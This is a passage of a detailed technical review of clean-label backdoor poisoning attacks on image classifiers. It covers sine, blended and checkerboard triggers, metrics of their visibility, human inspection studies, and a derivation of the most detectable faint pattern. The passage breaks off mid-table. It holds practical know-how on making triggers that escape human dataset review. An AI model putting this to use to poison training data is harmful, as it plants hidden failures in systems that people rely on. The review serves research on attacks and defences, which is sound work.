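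### How the attack has fared since

SIG has become a standard test for defenses, but not every experiment that uses its sine signal keeps the correct labels. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) took their sine trigger from Barni and colleagues but relabelled the poisoned images. They also blended the signal in at λ = 0.1 instead of adding it, and made each wave 40 pixels long, which is wider than a CIFAR-10 picture at its original size. The trigger's success rates of 63% to 90% on CIFAR-10, and 14% to 24% on larger photographs of flowers, therefore don't measure how well the clean-label attack works.

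Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) kept the labels correct in *Wicked Oddities*. They compared the sine signal with a patch and a blended picture on ResNet18, targeting class 0 of CIFAR-10 and class 1 of GTSRB. The table gives the success rates in percent when three different shares of the target class are poisoned.

| Trigger and choice of images | CIFAR-10, 5% | 10% | 20% | GTSRB, 5% | 10% | 20% |
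|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, random images | 30.8 | 45.0 | 78.3 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Blended, random images | 28.9 | 37.6 | 44.3 | 36.4 | 41.5 | 48.9 |
| SIG, random images | 50.3 | 60.5 | 78.5 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 48.7 |
| SIG, hard images | 81.7 | 85.4 | 90.5 | 51.8 | 56.1 | 56.6 |

When the images to poison were chosen at random, SIG was the strongest of the three triggers or level with the strongest. On traffic signs, poisoning four times as many images raised its success rate by only about one percentage point, much as Barni and colleagues had found.

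The experiment in the last row tests the explanation for why true labels make learning hard. If the network ignores the signal because it already recognizes the picture, the signal should work better on pictures that are hard to recognize. To find them, Nguyen and colleagues ran the target-class images through a network that others had trained on ordinary photographs, then picked the images least like their 50 nearest neighbors within the class. An airplane photographed from an odd angle might be one example. The attacker needs no data from any other class to select these images. On CIFAR-10, poisoning the hardest 5% of the class worked slightly better than poisoning a random 20%. The gain on traffic signs was much smaller, at 4 to 8 points.

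*UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023) followed the original traffic-sign recipe more closely, with true labels, six waves and a training amplitude of 20. It poisoned 30% of the target class and raised the test amplitude to 80. Before any defense was applied, success ranged from 17% to 74% over the ten target classes where the attack worked best. The average was about 55%, well below the 78% to 93% that Barni and colleagues reported for a weaker test signal. Barni and colleagues averaged only the seven easiest classes, which probably accounts for part of the difference. The size of the training set may also account for some of it. In one of the later *UltraClean* runs, 148 poisoned images made up 3% of the set, which implies about 5,000 images in total, compared with 16,000 in the original.

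The target class still affects how well the attack works. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested SIG on active learning, in which a system selects images for people to label. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the sine signal outperformed the trigger of Turner and colleagues for nearly every target class, but its success varied between classes. The poisoned images also went through 15 rounds of optimization, so the result does not show the effect of the sine signal alone.

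By 2026, SIG had become the baseline for newer fixed patterns. Yang and colleagues call it representative of attacks that need no training to design the trigger, and say that such attacks are much less effective when the attacker can poison only a few images. Their checkerboard pattern is meant to fix that. Researchers still test defenses against the version with hard images. After *SAGE* (2026) filtered a CIFAR-10 training set in which 10% of the target class carried the sine, the attack still succeeded 34% of the time.

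## How are limits on visibility set and measured?

A blend ratio of 0.2 and an amplitude of 20 aren't directly comparable, because the ratio is a share of a mixture and the amplitude is a number of brightness steps. Researchers put both on one scale by measuring how much the altered picture differs from the original. They either limit that difference in advance or report it afterwards.

### The largest change to any pixel

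A common perturbation budget is ε = 8/255, which means each pixel value can change by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. An added signal stays within this limit if its amplitude Δ is at most 8.

Blending at ratio λ changes each pixel value by λ(k−x), where k is the trigger picture's value and x is the original image's. Since k and x can differ by up to 255 steps, λ must be at most about 0.031 to guarantee a change within 8/255 for any two pictures. The usual benchmark setting of 0.2 is more than six times that and can change a value by 51 steps. Of the training ratios that Chen and colleagues tried on faces, only the 0.02 used with the cartoon stays within 8/255.

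The budget limits how much each pixel can change, regardless of how many pixels change or where they are. With a budget of 8/255, a pattern can change every pixel by 8 steps, but changing a single pixel by 9 steps exceeds the budget.

### The average change

Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared changes over all N values in the picture. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts that average to decibels, and a higher number means a closer match:

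MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Halving every change divides the MSE by four and adds about 6 dB to the PSNR.

A checkerboard that moves each pixel value up or down by 10 has an MSE of 100, which gives a PSNR of 28.1 dB. A sine wave of amplitude Δ has an MSE of Δ²/2, so Δ = 20 gives an MSE of 200 and a PSNR of 25.1 dB. For a key k of uniform random noise and an even mid-grey picture x, (k−x)² averages 255²/12. Blending the key in with weight λ then gives a PSNR of 10 log₁₀(12/λ²), or 24.8 dB at λ = 0.2.

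The table applies the same arithmetic to other triggers, ignoring clipping and rounding. All the figures are for a mid-grey picture.

| Trigger | Largest change possible on any picture | Largest change on mid-grey | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, Δ = 30, 28 pixels wide | 30 | 30 | 316 | 23.1 dB |
| Random key, λ = 0.2 | 51 | 25.5 | 217 | 24.8 dB |
| Sine, Δ = 20 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 25.1 dB |
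| White 3×3 patch, 32×32 picture | 255 | 127.5 | 143 | 26.6 dB |
| Checkerboard, ±10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 28.1 dB |
| Checkerboard, ±8 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 30.1 dB |
| Random key, λ = 0.1 | 25.5 | 12.75 | 54 | 30.8 dB |
| Random key, λ = 0.031 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 40.9 dB |

The opaque white patch has a better PSNR than the sine, even though it is easy to see. PSNR is based on the average error over all 1,024 pixels, and the patch changes only nine of them, so the score doesn't show how strong the change to those nine is. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* similarly criticizes MSE, when used for whole-image triggers, as insensitive to severe local distortions.

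Neither measure depends on where in the image the changes fall. Shuffling the sine wave's changes among the pixels would turn the bands into scattered noise but leave the PSNR the same.

When the trigger is blended, PSNR depends on the picture underneath. The random key at λ = 0.2 gives 18.8 dB on a black or white picture instead of 24.8 dB, because the key is further from the background on average. A PSNR for a blended trigger is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pictures it was measured on.

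### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches at the same place in both pictures and averages the results. For one pair of patches x and y, the usual formula is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's average value, σ² is its variance and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches. On the 0 to 255 scale, the small constants C₁ and C₂ are normally 6.5 and 58.5. Identical patches score 1.

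Unlike PSNR, SSIM depends on the texture around a change. Adding the ±10 checkerboard to a flat grey patch keeps the average brightness the same but raises the variance from 0 to 100, so the SSIM is 58.5/158.5, or 0.37. On a busy patch with a variance of 2,500, whose texture is uncorrelated with the checkerboard, the SSIM is 5,058.5/5,158.5, or 0.98. The PSNR is 28.1 dB in both cases. SSIM is closer to what people see here, since faint patterns are easier to spot on plain backgrounds.

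An even change in brightness barely affects SSIM. If every value in a mid-grey picture rises by 20, the PSNR is only 22.1 dB but the SSIM is 0.99. SSIM also stays high when a gradual ramp is added to a mid-grey background, because the ramp is nearly even within each small patch. SSIM is an average over patches, so a strong change in one corner can barely lower it when hundreds of other patches are unchanged.

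### A learned distance

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) measures the difference between two pictures inside a neural network that others have already trained to classify photographs. Despite its name, it is a distance: 0 means no difference, and higher numbers mean less similar pictures. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, write it as

d(x, x′) = Σⱼ (1/WⱼHⱼ) Σ ‖wⱼ ⊙ (oⱼ(x) − oⱼ(x′))‖²

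Here oⱼ is the output of layer j at one position, and the inner sum runs over all Wⱼ × Hⱼ positions in that layer. The weights wⱼ set how much each feature in the layer counts. In LPIPS, they are fitted to human judgements of how similar pairs of pictures look.

Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can have a large effect on LPIPS, as they can on the output of other neural networks. Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for changes of at most 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 13 steps out of 255, that raised LPIPS as far as possible. Nearly all of their test photographs ended up with an LPIPS above 0.5, although the team considers changes of this size almost imperceptible.

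LPIPS scores also don't carry over well from one image collection to another. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, added a fixed pattern of small blocks, each 5 steps lighter or darker. Its LPIPS was 0.0043 on the 32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10 and 0.055 on Belgian traffic signs at 224 pixels, about 13 times as high. The blocks were also larger on the traffic signs, so picture size may not be the only cause. Another table in the paper gives 0.003 for the same traffic-sign setting, but that matches the CIFAR-10 result for blocks 4 steps lighter or darker and looks like a copying mistake.

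### Why equal scores can look different

How well people see a faint pattern depends on how closely spaced its light and dark parts are. Vision researchers measure this spacing in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the field of view. People see faint patterns best at roughly 2 to 5 cycles per degree and less well at wider or narrower spacings.

The size of the picture on the screen therefore affects which trigger is easier to see. On a screen with 38 pixels per centimetre, viewed from 57 centimetres, one centimetre fills about one degree. If a CIFAR-10 picture appears at its original size, a six-wave sine has about 7 cycles per degree, and a checkerboard of single pixels has 19 along each row, which is hard to see. If the viewer enlarges the picture eight times, the sine drops to 0.9 cycles per degree and the checkerboard to 2.4. The checkerboard is then in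 the range where the eye is most sensitive, and the sine is below it. Enlarging the picture this way doesn't change its pixel values, so all the scores stay the same.

In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare several triggers in a row of small pictures. They note that readers might miss a trigger simply because the pictures are small, so they added enlarged versions. They still consider their own trigger imperceptible in the enlarged versions.

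The spacing of the sine's bands alone wouldn't hide them on a plain background. With Δ = 20 on mid-grey, their contrast is about 16% in pixel values, and people can see bands with a contrast below 1% under good conditions. The photograph needs texture or uneven lighting to hide such a wave.

Colour matters too, because the eye is more sensitive to changes in green than in blue. *A Set of Generalized Components* therefore changes the blended trigger's ratio from 0.2 in all three colours to 0.2 in red, 0.1 in green and 0.3 in blue. A grey key then changes the picture's brightness by roughly a third less, using the standard weights of about 21% red, 72% green and 7% blue. But the PSNR falls by 0.7 dB, and the largest possible change rises from 51 steps to about 77. By both measures the modified trigger changes the picture more, though it is probably harder to see.

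### Published scores for blended triggers

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports SSIM and LPIPS for a Hello Kitty image blended in at λ = 0.2 and for a white 3×3-pixel patch. Lin and colleagues report all three scores on ImageNet for an earlier blended trigger and for their own noise trigger at different strengths. The table compares these results with those for the block pattern.

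| Trigger | Pictures | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, λ = 0.2 | CIFAR-10 | | 0.495 | 0.019 | Abad and colleagues |
| Hello Kitty, λ = 0.2 | CIFAR-100 | | 0.534 | 0.020 | Abad and colleagues |
| Hello Kitty, λ = 0.2 | Tiny ImageNet | | 0.751 | 0.015 | Abad and colleagues |
| White patch | CIFAR-10 | | 0.942 | 0.018 | Abad and colleagues |
| White patch | Tiny ImageNet | | 0.937 | 0.107 | Abad and colleagues |
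| Earlier blended trigger | ImageNet | 19.3 dB | 0.824 | 0.297 | Lin and colleagues |
| Noise, weakest limit | ImageNet | 26.4 dB | 0.694 | 0.414 | Lin and colleagues |
| Noise, usual limit | ImageNet | 30.0 dB | 0.895 | 0.280 | Lin and colleagues |
| Noise, strictest limit | ImageNet | 34.1 dB | 0.906 | 0.191 | Lin and colleagues |
| Blocks, ±5 | CIFAR-10 | | 0.974 | 0.004 | Wang and colleagues |
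| Blocks, ±5 | Belgian traffic signs | | 0.959 | 0.055 | Wang and colleagues |

The measures often rank triggers differently, so a paper that reports only one score can make either of two triggers look better. On CIFAR-10, the blended cartoon is far worse than the patch by SSIM but about equal by LPIPS. On Tiny ImageNet, it is still worse by SSIM but seven times better by LPIPS. The noise trigger at its weakest limit is 7 dB better than the earlier blended trigger by PSNR but worse by SSIM and LPIPS.

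The SSIM column from Abad and colleagues also calls for some caution. Their second set of triggers, made separately for each picture and supposed to change no value by more than 8 steps, averaged an SSIM of about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. With the usual constants, a change that small can't push SSIM below about 0.29 except in very dark areas, so either the pixel scale or the changes must have differed from the description. The scores also hardly moved when the limit rose to 32 steps. If the pixel scale was the cause, the SSIM scores for the blended cartoon may be too low as well.

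### Where the cut-offs come from

Abad and colleagues write that people can generally perceive a difference when LPIPS exceeds 0.5, citing Ghazanfari and colleagues, who rely on *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020). That paper tested people but did not find a threshold at 0.5.

The test used photographs and versions of them with small changes designed to fool a classifier. Participants recruited online saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another picture for a second. They then said whether the two were the same or different. The researchers collected about 1,000 answers for each type of change at each of three limits. When the two pictures were identical, participants answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

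The table gives the share of "different" answers at each limit. Laidlaw and colleagues limited the second type by the overall length of the change. The table lists this limit as PSNR, calculated on the assumption that the photographs were 224 by 224 pixels.

| How the change was limited | Small change | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value | 2/255: 7% | 4/255: 11% | 8/255: 39% |
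| Overall length, as PSNR | 44 dB: 8% | 38 dB: 12% | 32 dB: 51% |
| LPIPS, first search method | 0.25: 7% | 0.5: 9% | 1: 25% |
| LPIPS, second search method | 0.25: 14% | 0.5: 27% | 1: 45% |

The limit of 0.5 was just the middle of three the researchers chose. At that limit, 9% or 27% of answers were "different", depending on how the researchers searched for the change. Even at a limit of 1, most answers were "same".

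Later papers also used the number on a different scale. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the fitted weights and took the square root of the sum, while the formula in *R-LPIPS* includes the weights and has no square root. Ignoring the weights, 0.5 on the first scale corresponds to 0.25 on the second.

The cut-off of 0.5 is far too lenient for blended triggers. Hello Kitty at λ = 0.2 scores about 0.02, yet Chen and colleagues found the same cartoon at the same ratio clearly visible in photographs of faces. The earlier blended trigger on ImageNet scores 0.297, also below the cut-off, although Lin and colleagues call it visibly intrusive.

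PSNR limits have even less evidence to support them. Lin and colleagues set a floor of 30 dB for the noise in *IU* because most other attacks described as invisible fell between 26 and 34 dB. During fitting, a penalty of max(0, 30 − PSNR) pushes the noise towards this floor and disappears once PSNR reaches 30 dB. At that level, each value typically changes by about 8 steps. The team didn't test the result on people. In an experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, participants answered "different" about half the time at roughly 32 dB, a slightly stricter limit.

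In the same experiment, 39% of answers at the 8/255 limit were "different", so that limit may not guarantee invisibility. The experiment doesn't give a threshold for blended pictures or waves, because its changes were tailored to each photograph. Its participants had also just seen the original, which someone checking a training set normally doesn't have.

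## Do people notice these triggers?

People who know what to look for rarely miss the standard blended picture or sine wave. At least three research teams have tested this, and none found that participants were wrong in more than 6% of judgements about either trigger. Researchers call the share of wrong answers the fooling rate, so a high rate means a well-hidden trigger. The term occasionally means something else, as in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), where it is the share of triggered pictures that the network assigns to the target class. That paper's average of 99.19% therefore doesn't measure whether people notice the trigger.

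### Judging pictures one at a time

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced a trigger that bends the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. Nguyen and Tran compared it with older triggers in a test with 40 people. They chose 25 photographs of traffic signs at random and made a triggered copy of each. The participants first learned how the attack works and what traces it leaves, then judged whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per trigger.

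Wang, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (2023). Their 40 participants also received a briefing, then each judged ten triggered and ten clean pictures per attack, giving 800 answers for each attack. The table gives the fooling rates from both tests in percent.

| Trigger | Nguyen and Tran: triggered | clean | all | Wang and colleagues: triggered | clean | all |
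|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended picture | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Sine wave | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Patch | 8.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 | | | |
| Imitation reflection | 2.3 | 13.1 | 7.7 | | | |
| Slight bending | 38.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 | 42.3 | 28.5 | 35.4 |

The "triggered" columns show how often participants took a triggered picture for a genuine one. The "clean" columns show how often they called an untouched picture poisoned. The "all" columns average the two. Wang and colleagues don't define their columns, but they say they follow the earlier test, and the numbers are consistent with that. With 400 answers about each kind of picture, the rates for the blended trigger correspond to eight missed triggers and seven false alarms.

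In the traffic-sign test, participants missed 14 of 1,000 blended pictures but wrongly flagged 101 of 1,000 clean ones. People who expect a faint second picture may see one in ordinary glare or clutter. False alarms were even more common for the imitation reflection, which fits this explanation because real photographs contain reflections too.

Nguyen and Tran don't give the blend ratio or the sine's amplitude. Wang and colleagues list the settings for their classification experiments, which used Hello Kitty at λ = 0.1 and a six-wave sine with Δ = 40 on 224 by 224 pixel photographs. If they used the same settings in the inspection test, as seems likely, the cartoon was still obvious at a blend ratio of 0.1, half the benchmark's usual 0.2. The sine was twice as strong as the one Barni and colleagues put in their training images, so this result doesn't show whether people would notice the weaker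 original.

### Comparing a picture with its original

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Ink*, made the task easier by showing 30 volunteers, all familiar with backdoor attacks, a clean picture and its triggered version together and asking which was clean. The table gives the fooling rates for five of the triggers and the PSNR, which is higher when the two versions are more similar.

| Trigger | ImageNet: PSNR | Fooling rate | CIFAR-10: PSNR | Fooling rate |
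|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended picture | 19.2 dB | 0% | 21.3 dB | 0% |
| Sine wave | 25.1 dB | 0% | 25.1 dB | 0% |
| Checkerboard-like mask | 38.7 dB | 38.3% | 38.9 dB | 16.7% |
| Colour hidden along edges (Poison Ink) | 41.6 dB | 53.3% | 43.0 dB | 46.7% |
| Changes to the lowest bit of pixel values | 51.1 dB | 51.7% | 51.1 dB | 43.3% |

No participant mistook a blended picture or a sine wave for the clean version, but they had the clean version for comparison. This test probably used the original training strength, since a sine with an amplitude of 20 gives a PSNR of 25.1 dB.

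The checkerboard-like mask is also a fixed whole-image pattern, and it is very faint: its PSNR implies a typical change of about 3 steps out of 255. Participants still picked the right picture 83% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 62% of the time on ImageNet. The pattern was about equally strong on both, so the difference may come from enlarging the small CIFAR-10 pictures on a screen, but Zhang and colleagues don't say how large the pictures appeared. They note that the mask is easy to see in smooth areas.

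These percentages may be less precise than they look. The team reports 1,500 answers per attack, but every fooling rate above zero is a multiple of 1/60. That would be very unlikely with 1,500 answers, so each rate may be based on about 60. If so, a measured rate of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. People would still have done clearly better than guessing on the mask, at 16.7%, but the 38.3% result would be borderline.

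### What a guesser would score

A fooling rate means little unless it is compared with the rate that random guessing would produce, which depends on the test. Someone guessing at random is wrong half the time when choosing between two pictures, and 80% of the time when picking the one poisoned picture out of five.

When participants judge pictures one at a time and half of them carry a trigger, guessing gives an average fooling rate of 50%. This holds however suspicious the guesser is. Someone who calls a share q of all pictures poisoned, without looking, misses a share 1−q of the triggered ones and wrongly accuses a share q of the clean ones. The average is

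[(1−q) + q] / 2 = 1/2

Random guessing has no fixed error rate on triggered pictures alone. Someone who calls a random fraction q of pictures poisoned will miss 1−q of the triggered ones, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. Nguyen and Tran overlook this when they describe the 38.6% error rate for their trigger as not far from the 50% of random selection. Their participants called 17.4% of the clean pictures poisoned, and someone guessing at that rate would have missed 82.6% of the triggered ones. The participants' overall error rate of 28.0% can fairly be compared with 50%, and it shows that they could often see the bending.

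*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest fooling rate in recent work. The researchers built their trigger into the internal steps of an image generator and used a classifier to optimise it. They briefed 20 people on typical triggers and asked them to find the one poisoned picture in each group of five, with 200 groups per image collection. The fooling rates were 80.78%, 80.43% and 79.45%, about the 80% expected from random guessing.

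To compare this with the earlier tests, suppose a participant knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest. The fooling rate is then

(1−s) × the rate for pure guessing

The 28.0% fooling rate for slight bending gives s = 0.44. With the same s, the rate would be about 45% if people saw five pictures, and the 1.9% for the blended trigger would become about 3%. This conversion is rough, since seeing several pictures together may help or distract people, but the gap between the blended trigger and the optimised one remains very large.

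Part of that gap may exist because the poisoned pictures were AI-generated. The team notes that flaws in such pictures make triggers harder to identify. The participants also saw no blended pictures or sine waves, so we don't know how well they would spot an easy trigger.

*Megatron* (2024) describes another optimised trigger that people struggled to find. Volunteers had to say which of two pictures was clean and which was poisoned. For about half of the samples, they were right less than 48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test, volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how alike the two pictures looked, and more than half of the poisoned samples scored above 4.9.

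Wang and colleagues also report a fooling rate near chance, but for a different question. Their own trigger is a visible object, such as a harness that an image generator adds to a photograph of a dog. Participants had to tell these pictures from genuine photographs of dogs in harnesses, and were wrong 51.3% of the time. This rate can't be compared with the 1.9% for blended pictures, because participants could see the harness and were judging only whether it was real.

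### Why papers still call the blended trigger invisible

Many papers call a whole family of attacks "invisible" without testing each one on people. Wang and colleagues list the blended picture and the sine wave under "invisible attacks" in a table, but the same table shows that participants spotted them about 98% and 99% of the time. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* cites earlier work for the idea that blending can make poisoned training images inconspicuous to human observers.

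The claim that people miss the trigger is more plausible for the original attack than for the benchmark version. Chen and colleagues blended the cartoon into training images at ratios well below any that the inspection tests are known to have used, but they did not test whether people would notice it.

Other claims rest on calculations. Wu and colleagues concluded that most attacks in their benchmark are stealthy because image-quality scores differed little between clean and poisoned pictures. In their 2019 work on detection, Xiang and colleagues called a global pattern imperceptible "even under careful human inspection" because it changed each value by only about 0.0051 on a scale of 0 to 1. That is 1.3 steps out of 255, less than half the typical change made by the checkerboard-like mask. Xiang and colleagues may be right about so faint a pattern, but the mask shows that a small change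 in pixel values isn't enough to establish that people won't notice a trigger.

### Fainter triggers and unprepared viewers

None of these studies varied the blend ratio while keeping the pictures and the task the same, so they don't show where between 0.02 and 0.1 people start noticing the cartoon, or whether random noise at 0.2 is harder to see than a cartoon at a lower ratio. Comparing results across the studies doesn't answer either question, because the photographs, tasks and probably the display sizes differed.

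The tests that included blended pictures used randomly chosen photographs, but an attacker can choose photographs that hide the trigger. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* proposes choosing ones with complex backgrounds. Its evidence is a set of example pictures, so how much this helps hide the trigger from people is still unmeasured.

Whether people have been told to look for a trigger probably matters a great deal. *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) tested people on images that hide a second picture, which appears when software shrinks them. Fewer than 10% of the 78 subjects noticed any manipulation, and only two recognized the attack, even though every photograph contained an exaggerated version of it with extra visual flaws. In a quiz where subjects had to select the attacked images, those who had just learned about the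 attack found more of them than those who had known about it before, but also raised more false alarms. These rates don't carry over to blended cartoons, which leave different traces, but they suggest that people can overlook visible flaws when nobody has told them to look.

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test to a real dataset review. They hired 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Each set had one picture in ten poisoned, using a different attack for each set. Three different people checked each set. They saw every picture with its label and decided whether the picture was clean and matched the label. The study doesn't mention any briefing on what triggers look like.

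| Kind of poisoning | Poisoned pictures that reviewers missed |
|---|---|
| False label, no trigger | 8.3% |
| False label and trigger, average of ten attacks | 10.8% |
| True label, altered picture, average of five attacks | over 86% |

Someone who flagged 10% of the pictures at random would miss 90%, so the reviewers did barely better than chance when the labels were true. Their miss rate was low for the ten attacks with false labels, which included blended random noise. They probably spotted those pictures by the wrong label rather than the trigger, because they did slightly better on pictures that had a false label and no trigger.

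Three of the five attacks with true labels were versions of the optimised *Narcissus* trigger, one of which could change pixel values by up to 16 steps. None of the five used a sine wave or an ordinary blended picture, so professional reviewers might still catch a strong sine wave on correctly labelled pictures, although the briefed participants in the other tests had a clear advantage. Zeng and colleagues also leave the effect of image resolution to future work.

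Poisoned pictures can be far rarer than one in ten, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. The reviewers in this study wrongly flagged 9.13% of clean pictures. Suppose 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures have a blended trigger. In an experiment by Tajalli and colleagues, that was enough for the attack to succeed about 95% of the time. At the error rates from the traffic-sign test, reviewers would catch 148 of the 150 but also flag about 5,000 clean pictures, so only one flagged picture in 35 would be poisoned. At the lower error rates that Wang and colleagues found, about one flagged picture in seven would be poisoned.

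Actual reviewers might do worse, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and at three seconds per picture the job would take about 42 hours. But because the trigger is fixed, anyone who laid the flagged pictures side by side would have a good chance of noticing the same cartoon in well over a hundred of them.

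## Which faint fixed patterns can a classifier learn?

Barni and colleagues chose their ramp and sine wave by judgement and left the search for a better signal to later work. Yang and colleagues searched mathematically for the fixed pattern that stands out most from ordinary photographs when no pixel value may change by more than a set amount. They found a checkerboard of one-pixel squares, alternately slightly lighter and darker. Adding it to just 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images produced a working backdoor in the trained network, while random noise with the same limit did not.

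### How much a pattern stands out

An added trigger shifts every picture in the same direction, δ. A network can detect the shift easily if pictures rarely differ from one another in that direction. For example, making a whole photograph slightly brighter is a poor trigger because photographs already vary a lot in brightness.

Yang and colleagues measure this with the score

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of clean images. It records how much each pixel value varies and how closely each pair of values varies together. Because the formula uses the inverse of Σ, the score is high in directions where clean images vary little.

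Suppose that pictures have only two pixels, each with a variance of 1, and that the two have a correlation of 0.9, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. For a shift of (a, b), the score works out as

(a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19

The smooth shift (1, 1) scores 0.2/0.19, or 1.05. The alternating shift (1, −1) scores 3.8/0.19, or 20. Both change each pixel by 1, so they have the same largest change and the same PSNR, but the alternating shift scores 19 times as high.

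The two scores differ because the sum of the two pixels has a variance of 3.8, while their difference has a variance of only 0.2. The smooth shift raises the sum by 2, which is about one standard deviation. The alternating shift raises the difference by 2, which is about 4.5 standard deviations. Each score is the square of the shift measured in standard deviations.

The general formula comes from the Fisher discriminant ratio, a standard measure of how well a weighted sum of measurements separates two groups. Here the groups are clean pictures and the same pictures with the trigger. For weights w and amplitude Δ, the ratio is the squared gap between the group averages divided by the sum of their variances:

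Δ²(w·δ)² / (2wᵀΣw)

The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ and give a ratio of ½Δ²δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. Doubling the amplitude quadruples the ratio for every pattern, so the best pattern is the same at any amplitude.

Other theoretical work supports the idea that low-variation directions suit an attacker. Seddik and Seddik define a trigger's strength as the square root of the same score, although their description in words reverses the formula and calls a trigger strong where the data vary. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) proved that, for data with a bell-shaped distribution and a fixed shift of a given length, the attacker does best by shifting in the direction where clean data vary least. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, even a tiny shift that way is enough. They suggest that this explains why imperceptible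 triggers can work, since real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

Their simulation fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. It used two-dimensional data, and the attack worked best when the shift was perpendicular to the line between the two classes. The data also varied least in that direction, so the experiment doesn't show which property mattered.

Flynn and colleagues proved a similar result for linear classifiers trained with squared error. They also trained ResNet18 on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the whole training set poisoned, and tried triggers along directions in which the images varied by different amounts. The attack again worked best along directions in which the images varied least. Both theories assume false labels, so they don't show that a network will learn such a trigger from correctly labelled images.

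### From the score to a checkerboard

An attacker using the formula directly would have to estimate Σ from many clean images. Yang and colleagues avoid this by making two assumptions.

They first require the pattern to change all three colours equally, so that it affects only brightness. Without this rule, the highest-scoring pattern might be an unusual shift in colour balance. They argue that such a shift, even if rare in photographs, may not be a reliable cue for different kinds of network.

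They then assume that each pixel tends to resemble the pixels directly above, below, left and right of it. Let gᵢ be the pattern's value at pixel i, between −1 and 1. The score becomes

a Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + b Σ gᵢ²

where a and b are positive constants. The first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels and measures the contrast between them. The second runs over all pixels and measures the pattern's overall strength.

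The exact maximum takes only a few steps to find. Two values between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so each pair of neighbours adds at most 4a, and each pixel adds at most b. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere at once. In row u and column v, its value is

(−1)ᵘ⁺ᵛ

Only the checkerboard and its negative can do this. If one pixel is +1, its neighbours must be −1, their neighbours +1, and so on across the picture. These patterns don't depend on a or b, or on whether every pair of neighbours counts equally, so the attacker has no constants to estimate.

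The formula also lets us compare older triggers. Across the 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, the six-wave sine has about 8% of the checkerboard's neighbour contrast at the same amplitude, and the ramp has about 0.01%. This fits the earlier finding that networks had trouble detecting a ramp in photographs of traffic signs.

The best pattern depends on which pixels count as neighbours. In a checkerboard, diagonal neighbours have the same value, so they add no contrast. If a diagonal pair counts for more than about 0.52 of a side-by-side pair, one-pixel stripes score higher than a checkerboard on a 32-pixel square. If the smallest unit is a block of two by two pixels, the best pattern is a checkerboard of blocks. Limiting the overall length of the change instead, as in the two theories above, would produce a checkerboard that fades towards the edges.

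The derivation also ignores clipping, which removes the lighter half of the checkerboard in a pure white area. Yang and colleagues argue that clipping weakens the contrast without changing the best pattern, as long as it affects all pixels in the same way on average.

The proof shows which pattern scores highest under these assumptions, but a high score doesn't guarantee a high attack success rate. Yang and colleagues treat building the pattern and getting a network to learn it as separate problems, and they studied the second by experiment. Earlier researchers had already used checkerboards as triggers, including in attacks with false labels, but had chosen them without deriving them.

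### Eight patterns under the same conditions

To compare patterns, the team added each one to 20 airplane photographs in CIFAR-10 and kept the labels correct. That is 0.4% of the airplanes and 0.04% of the training set. The patterns changed each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255, in both training and testing. The team trained ResNet18 from scratch for 100 passes and averaged the results of five runs.

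The table lists the attack success rates. Its middle column gives each pattern's neighbour contrast as a share of the checkerboard's, calculated from the first sum in the formula.

| Pattern | Neighbour contrast | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise: any value from −10 to 10, chosen separately for each colour | about 17% in each colour | 0.64% |
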